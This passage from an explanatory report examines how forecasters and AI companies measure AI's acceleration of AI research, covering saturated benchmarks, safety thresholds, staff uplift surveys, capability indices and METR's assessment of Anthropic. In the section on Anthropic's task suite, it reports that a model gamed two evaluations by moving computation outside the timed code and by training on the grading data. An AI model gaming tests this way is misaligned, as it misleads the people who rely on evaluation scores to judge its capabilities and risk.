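For software engineering, Clark relied on SWE-bench and METR's time horizons. He called SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability and suggested that the last few points below 100% might be noise in the benchmark. OpenAI's audit, published ten weeks earlier, points to a bigger problem, because a model could not reach 93.9% by solving only the fair tasks. The time horizons are stronger evidence. Clark noted that many research chores, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, while the best 50% horizon had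 reached about 12 hours. But the best 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would complete five tasks in a row only about a third of the time, so a person would still have to catch its mistakes. Clark made a similar calculation about safety, warning that a technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of AI would be only about 60% accurate after 500 generations.

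The evidence on research skills is mixed. Agents had nearly solved CORE-Bench, and the best score on MLE-bench had risen from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. Clark wrote that agents achieved about half of the improvement that human developers had on PostTrainBench. Their scores of 25% to 28% closed up to 47% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. But putting worked examples in the prompt raises the untrained models' score to 18.1%, and the best agent closed only 30% of the gap from there. Agents have since improved a lot on this benchmark, as Clark expected.

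The premise about creativity matters most. Clark argued that the field mainly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally, and he thought AI could not yet produce them. In one project, mathematicians used a Google system on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. AI has gone much further in mathematics since May 2026, so this caveat is partly out of date. However, a proof is easier to check than a research direction that takes a month of computing to test, and Clark suspected that mathematics might be an exception.

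Even if AI research needs little creativity, a forecaster shouldn't use Clark's date as the date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or attach a SAR's speedup to it. Clark wrote that uncreative systems could still improve themselves, but more slowly. A model that trains its successor alone could meet his definition while making slower progress than a company whose researchers work with AI. It also wouldn't need to match the best human researcher's taste, as a SAR must.

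Saturated benchmarks can't support the last premise, which supplies the date, because a score that has reached 95% has no trend left to extend. Clark offers no calculation that leads from any of the scores to 2028 or to 60%, so both figures are his judgment of the evidence as a whole. His forecast is on the early side. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automating coding alone was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, while Kwa's model put 99% automation of research in 2032.

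Clark's best defense is that he asked readers to consider the trend across many benchmarks, while acknowledging that each has flaws. A lower bound is also the right kind of evidence that AI can do a particular part of the job, and he had lower bounds for many parts. He noted that AI had usually gone from barely succeeding on a test to doing well on it within months. That pattern has held since he wrote, as time horizons have reached about a working week.

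Combining many benchmarks removes errors only if the errors are independent, and these benchmarks share most of their weaknesses. If agents are much worse at choosing experiments or noticing that a result is misleading, nearly every benchmark in the collection will miss it. The benchmarks are therefore strong evidence that AI can automate much of the engineering in AI research, but they give little reason to expect the rest to be automated in 2028 rather than 2032.

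### How companies define their thresholds

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is dangerous. Their safety policies require stronger precautions once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, so the companies have to work out from test results whether a new model can do that.

In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold had two alternative criteria. The first was that AI could "substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. The second was that automated research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its rate. Anthropic had updated the threshold by the time its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August.

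The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it fully automates AI research or leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, and another for AI that could, at about the same cost, fully do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

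These definitions use the same quantities as takeoff models. OpenAI's "High" is a labor-equivalent, and the doublings are progress multipliers. Neither is a benchmark score, so the companies have to convert scores into these quantities, as forecasters do. Anthropic warns that doubling its headcount or the output of each employee would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress. It also counts only the acceleration that AI causes, since a company could speed up by hiring people or buying chips.

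### Anthropic's saturated task suite

Anthropic had been using a set of automated research tasks to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. A model that failed tasks any capable AI researcher could do was very unlikely to accelerate research dramatically. Passing did not show that a model had reached the threshold, since it might still lack other skills the job requires. Once models passed, Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that they were below the threshold.

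Anthropic estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach certain scores, which makes the results for Mythos Preview unusually informative.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, the code that runs an operation on a chip | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | 399× | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |
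| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

These scores have no upper limit, except on the compiler task, so they can keep rising after a model passes the human reference. But there is no human reference for the higher scores, such as a 52-fold speedup of language-model training. If every further fourfold gain took as long as the first, a person would need about 11 to 23 hours to achieve that speedup. The true figure is probably higher, perhaps much higher, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

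The kernel task shows how unstable such conversions are. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 did slightly less than a person would in eight hours. With the experimental scaffold, it did more than a person would in 40 hours. A company that used this task to estimate labor could get answers that differ by a factor of five for the same model.

High scores also became harder to trust. In the language-model task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved computation outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found and trained on the data used for grading. Anthropic excluded these attempts, and people checked every top-scoring run.

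With the suite saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also used staff surveys and an index combining many benchmarks, and published examples of the model's failures. In one, an employee asked the model to check a tutorial it had written, and kept finding errors after the model had checked it. In another, the model gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that a single test would have settled. It also ran about 160 more experiments on an optimization task, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement.

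These examples are better evidence about research ability than another perfect score would be, because they show how the model behaves when no automatic grader corrects it. But the company selected these few cases, and outsiders can't tell how often such failures happen or how much they slow research. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for its decision was hard to convey when the model did so well on anything suitable for a formal test.

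Later in the year, Anthropic used the same reasoning in its system card for Claude Opus 5, again arguing that the model is not close to substituting for research staff. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that such decisions come down to "vibes" and disagreed with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's replacement tests

OpenAI responded to saturation by building harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on a suite of five tests. The suite, introduced with OpenAI's previous model, replaced one benchmark that was becoming saturated and another that included unsolvable problems.

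The most relevant test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which is below the level OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability. Because the bugs come from internal work, models are less likely to have seen the solutions than on a public benchmark. With so few tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 88%. Debugging is also only part of a researcher's job, and OpenAI chose it as a possible early sign of broader research ability.

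Some of the other tests have scoring rules that create new ceilings. In one, the agent shortens the training time of a small language model, and its score is the fraction of the original time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training 3.6 times as fast. Doubling that speed would raise the score to 86%, and doubling it again would add only seven points. On the same scale, Anthropic's results for its own training task would be 97% for Opus 4.6 and 98% for Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview's speedup was 50% larger. A forecaster should convert such scores back into speedups before estimating a rate of progress.

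OpenAI's shorter version of PostTrainBench gives full marks to an agent that matches the developers' own trained model, so it can't measure performance above that level. The revised MLE-bench has 72 competitions, some of them from 2025 and 2026, and ranks each solution against strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing power. OpenAI thinks this version distinguishes better between models, even though it is closer to saturation than the original. However, the new scoring drops the comparison with human competitors, which was the original's main attraction for forecasters.

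OpenAI still had a test that its best model had not passed, so it relied less than Anthropic on an executive's impressions. However, someone had to decide what score would indicate "High" capability. Passing also wouldn't establish the effect of giving every researcher an assistant, and OpenAI notes that success on its small training task doesn't show that a model can design and run training at the largest scale.

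### Harder tests and MirrorCode

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks the pessimism about saturation is exaggerated. On an Epoch podcast, he argued that anyone who finds a useful task that AI can't do after half a day of trying has the start of a new benchmark. Good benchmarks can take years to saturate. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years, even though a new generation of reasoning models appeared in that time. Burnham would even welcome a benchmark that AI saturated on the day of its release, because it would replace a vague impression of progress with a definite result.

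That defense works well for people who want to know what AI can do now. Forecasters also need to know how fast it is improving, which requires putting old and new tests on the same scale. Two tests can be connected only if some models score between the floor and the ceiling on both. When Anthropic put hundreds of benchmarks on a common scale, most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its position on the scale very uncertain. Harder tests therefore have to be available before the old ones saturate, and building them now takes more money and expertise.

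MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, is meant to avoid saturation by using one kind of task at many levels of difficulty. An agent has to recreate an existing command-line program. It gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run any number of times, but not the source code. The programs can range from utilities of a few dozen lines to, in principle, some of the largest software ever written. Developers can report the program size at which agents start to fail, and add bigger programs when agents improve.

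In early experiments, an agent recreated a program of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown-formatted text into web pages. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who leads the project, guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. On programs of about 100,000 lines, agents made substantial progress but did not finish. Adamczewski had meant the benchmark to be very hard, yet agents saturated many of its early tasks before its release.

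MirrorCode could measure progress on precisely specified software over a much wider range than SWE-bench does. Its tasks are easy to check, because the agent can always compare its program with the original, and AI already does best on tasks of this kind. Task sizes are given in lines of code and the human times are guesses, so the results don't yet give a labor-equivalent. To use them in a takeoff model, a forecaster would also need to know how much of AI research consists of such tasks, which Burnham raised as an open question.

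Adamczewski worries more than Burnham about the gap between benchmarks and reality. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy much more than it did. He suspects that something about long, real-world projects is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark. They discussed one remedy, having people grade the results, which becomes affordable when a benchmark has only a few very large tasks. A panel of experienced researchers could judge an agent's choice of experiments this way, although they might need weeks of computing to find out whether it chose well.

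## Employee-reported speedups as a substitute for benchmark scores

Forecasters have to guess what benchmark score would mean that AI can do all of a company's coding, even if the benchmark never saturates. They can instead ask programmers how much faster they work with AI (their "coding uplift") and extrapolate from the answers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave coding uplift the most weight in the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the automated coder (AC).

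The main reason given for using reported speedups instead of time horizons was that the target is easier to set. Forecasters have proposed such different time horizons for the AC that its date is uncertain by three and a half years, even if every doubling takes four months. A forecaster who thinks the uplift at AC could be anywhere from 10 to 40 is uncertain by only about two doublings, or less than a year at five months each.

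The shape of the trend also matters less. Time-horizon forecasts depend heavily on when the trend bends upward, but the uplift at AC is a finite number, so ordinary exponential growth can reach it. The group expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but this changes the forecast date much less than it does with time horizons.

### Kokotajlo's calculation

The simplest version of the method has three inputs: the present uplift u, the uplift at AC U, and a doubling time d. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The wait is then:

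months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026.

He chose the present uplift by weighing several kinds of evidence. METR's second developer trial, which found a speedup of 1.04 among new participants, gave him roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's report that its staff estimated their uplift at about 4 was at the high end. He also had a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for all research labor, not only coding. Greenblatt's similar guesses, published through Redwood Research in April, were about 1.55 for all labor and 1.75 for research engineering.

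The median uplift at AC in the full AI Futures Model is 32. The group lowered it to 20 because the model leaves out companies' use of AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
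| Present uplift of 1.75 | 4.7 | 23 | July 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 10 at AC | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

More than tripling the uplift at AC, from 10 to 32, delays the date by only nine months. The present uplift has little effect on the date if it is around 2, but a large effect if it is close to 1. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.08 removes a whole doubling, and no survey or trial has measured uplift precisely enough to distinguish those two values.

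### Whether a large uplift means no engineers

A reader of the update asked how a speedup could show that a company was ready to dismiss its programmers. Uplift measures people and AI working together, but the AC has to work without people. If engineers still had to do 5% of the coding and AI did the rest instantly, uplift would be 20 by Amdahl's law, so the company would have reached Kokotajlo's target while still needing its engineers.

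The full model deals with this by representing coding as a range of tasks, from easy to very hard for AI. A forecaster has to specify how much AI helps now, how task difficulty is distributed, and the level of capability at which AI can do all the tasks. In the time-horizon version, the horizon trend determines that level. In the uplift version, the forecaster instead enters how fast uplift is currently growing, and the model derives the level consistent with it. The simulation then calculates when a company reaches that level.

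The model's S-shaped automation curve has a ceiling above 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. The group thinks it's unrealistic for people to stay better at some important coding tasks forever. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long the hardest few percent of tasks will take to automate. The uplift method is less sensitive than the time-horizon method to the number chosen for AC, but it still relies on the model's assumption about the hardest tasks.

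### Revenue as a third anchor

The group also extrapolated the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave this method only a minor role, partly because it was unclear how much revenue would indicate artificial general intelligence. The August version relates revenue to capability instead of time. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the forecasters guessed a company's revenue when it first had an AC.

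That guess matters more than the uplift at AC. The forecasters expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a threshold ten times higher delays AC by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and on how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers, neither of which measures how well AI can write code.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the AC. This struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident in his forecast.

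The agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate studies. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods, and he had already published a median of mid-2028. The group tried to choose inputs without looking at the results first, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen ones that confirmed its existing views. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same projection of future capability, so if that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early.

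According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, uplift had reached 17% of what the AI 2027 scenario predicted for that point, while revenue had reached 80% and later moved ahead of the prediction. A forecaster can still get the same AC date from both measures if they assume different growth rates or set one target much further away. But revenue gives some independent information, because employees' mistaken impressions of their own productivity don't affect it.

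### The August forecasts

Lifland and colleagues combined the three methods and then adjusted the results by judgment.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date the three-input calculation gives with his numbers, partly because uplift in the full model accelerates as AI approaches the AC. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. Although the three forecasters use the same model, their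 medians are more than two years apart.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced these forecasts within three months in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They concluded that a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the AC, would probably arrive in 2027, based mainly on a new estimate of the pace of AI progress. Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift alone gave mid-2028, later than their other methods.

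### What Anthropic asked its staff

Kokotajlo's doubling time came mainly from two figures that Anthropic published about seven months apart. Staff estimated the uplift at 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to about 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the AI Futures Project treated it as though it had come out when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthened the doubling time from two months to 3.5. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

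| Model | People surveyed | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7, of whom 6 gave a number | Median 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Median 2.0, mean 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 130 | Geometric mean of about 4 |

Very little evidence supports the first figure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the six researchers estimated gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100% after trying early versions of the model for at least two hours. Their median estimate is 25%, but the geometric mean, the statistic Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is 35%. Starting from 35% gives a corrected doubling time of 4.0 months instead of 3.5. A larger staff survey by Anthropic in 2025 found an average gain of 50%, which would give a doubling time of 4.9 months.

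The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the Opus 4.6 results, in which estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with a mean of 152%. One person's estimate can change the mean substantially. If all 16 people gave a number, leaving out the highest would lower the mean to about 115%.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) reports that technical staff estimated their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" and that their answers varied widely. Anthropic did not publish the question it asked them. Redwood Research lists several things that "4x" could mean. A company might value its AI as much as having everyone work four times as fast without it. It might instead value its AI as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less than the speedup. Or last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI, even though nobody would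 have chosen to do all of it by hand.

Greenblatt argued that 4x would be a radical result only under the first meaning. If he believed it, his median for the AC would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure much closer to 1.5x.

Anthropic took the reported 4x uplift seriously but estimated that overall AI progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It thought that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40x. Greenblatt estimated that 5x would be enough, and that the AI Futures Model implied about 8x. Even an accurate survey would therefore leave a large disagreement about what speed of progress to enter in a takeoff model.

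### METR's review of a related survey

In May 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not automate research. METR found that the survey gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk".

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same option as those who put it at 49%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticizes the survey's introduction, which told employees that Anthropic would use the results to help rule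 out a dangerous level of capability. This might have encouraged them to understate what the model could do.

Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research.

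These criticisms apply only partly to the uplift figures. The problem with the answer options doesn't arise when a question asks for a number, but the small sample still affects the Opus 4.6 estimates. METR's doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work applies to all the uplift figures. The framing might have pushed answers down, whereas developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped. If Anthropic's surveys framed their questions differently, that could explain part of the change between them.

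### Constant and growing bias

Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that the growth rate is still usable unless the bias has grown. If they always report three times AI's true contribution (the uplift minus 1), the reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 correspond to true uplifts of 1.08 and 2. The contribution grows twelvefold either way, so the doubling time is right even though both levels are wrong. A forecaster could take the growth rate from the surveys and the present level from another source.

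This works only if the bias in employees' estimates is proportional to AI's contribution. If they instead always overstated their uplift by 0.2, the true figures would be 1.05 and 3.8, and AI's contribution would have grown 56-fold. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. An error half that size could account for most of the 25% gain that staff reported for Sonnet 4.5.

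If employees overstate their speedup by more as time goes on, the estimated doubling time will be too short. Suppose the 1.25 was accurate but the true uplift with Mythos Preview was 2 instead of 4. AI's contribution would then have grown only fourfold, and after the same correction for the capability trend, the doubling time would be 6.3 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the AC would arrive in November 2028 instead of November 2027.

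His own medians imply that the bias did grow. Extrapolating them back from August 2026 gives an uplift of 1.23 in September 2025, almost exactly what staff reported. Treating Mythos Preview as if it had come out on trend, in October 2026, gives an uplift of 2.3, well below the reported 4.

The bias in these reports is likely to grow, for several reasons. First, people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In METR's example of the engineer who writes code and documents, a rise in AI's coding speedup from twofold to fivefold increases the apparent time saving by two doublings, but the value of the work by only 1.6. People may also be too enthusiastic about a new model. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's employees claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller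 than the employees first thought, or different in kind.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the value question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been in its trials, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

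Asking the same people about different years avoids changes in the sample and the wording. In METR's survey, the median respondent remembered a value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of 6.9 months, which would put the AC in January 2029 if the other inputs stayed the same. The forecast for 2027 implies a doubling time of about 20 months and an AC in late 2033.

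These figures are a check on the Anthropic surveys, but not a replacement for them. Over a third of the respondents were academics or PhD students, only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the 2025 figure depends on respondents' memory. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys that ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers rather than relying on each employee's view of their own work.

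### What benchmarks are still needed for

A survey covers only models that people have already used. To forecast uplift from future models, the AI Futures Model uses the benchmark-based ECI, which it sets at 161 in August 2026 and increases by 15 points a year. If AI's contribution doubles every five months, each doubling corresponds to about 6 points, and Kokotajlo's 4.25 doublings put the AC at an ECI of about 188.

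The date then depends on how fast the index rises. AI would reach 188 in 21 months at 15 points a year, 32 months at 10, and 16 months at 20.

The correction for Mythos Preview also depends on benchmarks, because it uses the model's position on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Saturation left that position very uncertain. The correction assumes that Mythos Preview was about five and a half months ahead of the trend. Each month of error in that figure moves the AC date by a little over a month if the forecaster uses the corrected doubling time.

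## Inferring acceleration from the overall pace of AI progress

Forecasters can use benchmark conversions, field trials and staff surveys to calculate how much AI speeds up research. They can also work backward, by measuring how fast capabilities are rising, comparing that with an earlier period, and estimating how much of any acceleration AI caused. This avoids converting scores into labor and labor into progress. But capability has no natural unit, so the measured pace depends on the scale used, and a company's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research.

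### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a change of pace over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the ability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

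C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. The researchers fitted all the values of C, D and α at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

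The fit can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. On that scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published ECI converts this scale to more convenient numbers. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

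When a forecaster divides one rate of progress by another, the unit of capability cancels out, but the ratio still depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark score. Under the formula above, going from 95% to 99% on a benchmark takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 84%. If the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks followed a normal distribution instead, going from 95% to 99% would take only about 70% as much. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether progress has sped up when a model is near the top of many benchmarks.

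### Detecting a twofold acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated benchmark scores with a known acceleration, fitted two straight lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models, and checked whether the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if the acceleration applied to every model. The delay depended much more on the amount of noise than on the size of the acceleration. Increasing the noise from half the moderate level to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

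The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that the pace of progress had doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method detected every real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

In the real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI systems could do little research at the time, so the near-doubling had some other cause.

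A break can also be a one-time jump that looks like a faster pace when a line is fitted to the data. To allow for this, Epoch AI compares seven trend shapes, including a constant rate, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others.

### A company threshold based on the trend

Benchmark trends could also replace some of the judgment in companies' safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated AI research that outsiders could check. A company would cross it if AI progressed at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. The rate of progress would be the company's gain in ECI points divided by the time between its models, and the past trend would be the company's rate in a fixed earlier period.

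These numbers are meant to reconcile OpenAI's threshold, which refers to five times the usual pace over several months, with Anthropic's, which refers to twice the usual pace. Three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at twice the usual pace also produces 12 extra months.

Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's index rose 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, well below a ratio of 5.

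A ratio that depends on two models is sensitive to errors in their scores. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. An error of four points in Mythos Preview's 16-point gain would move the ratio to 2.0 or 3.3. Neither would change the conclusion, but a company closer to the threshold could easily be misclassified.

The proposed threshold also misses a slower but longer acceleration. A company that progressed at twice its old rate for a year would gain the same 12 extra months that the proposal treats as equivalent, but its ratio would never exceed 2. Anterola and colleagues describe their threshold as a minimum that companies can tighten. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, but argue that unusually fast progress might justify precautions whatever its cause.

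### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure and explain a company's acceleration. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews and a review of data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free AI usage, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

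METR also saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try those models itself. The internal dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, or even if it is never released.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the main analysis, the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

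The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, particularly about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This wider range is a better guide to what the public data can establish, and its lower end would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

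Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 estimate too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing its scores with theirs could be misleading, and the lower figure would not be a reason to revise the 1.9 estimate.

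METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed among themselves.

Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, which makes the assessment more informative than a company's own statement. But the published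 evidence supports the estimate of the pace much better than it supports the explanation.

Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the risk report. The difference between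 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

### From a doubled pace to an AI-attributed 1.7

A takeoff model needs only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. Lifland and colleagues put this at 1.7 times the historical pace. The figure follows from multiplying the increase in pace by AI's share of it:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the pace, with AI responsible for either half of the increase or METR's 80%.

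| Pace relative to the earlier period | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

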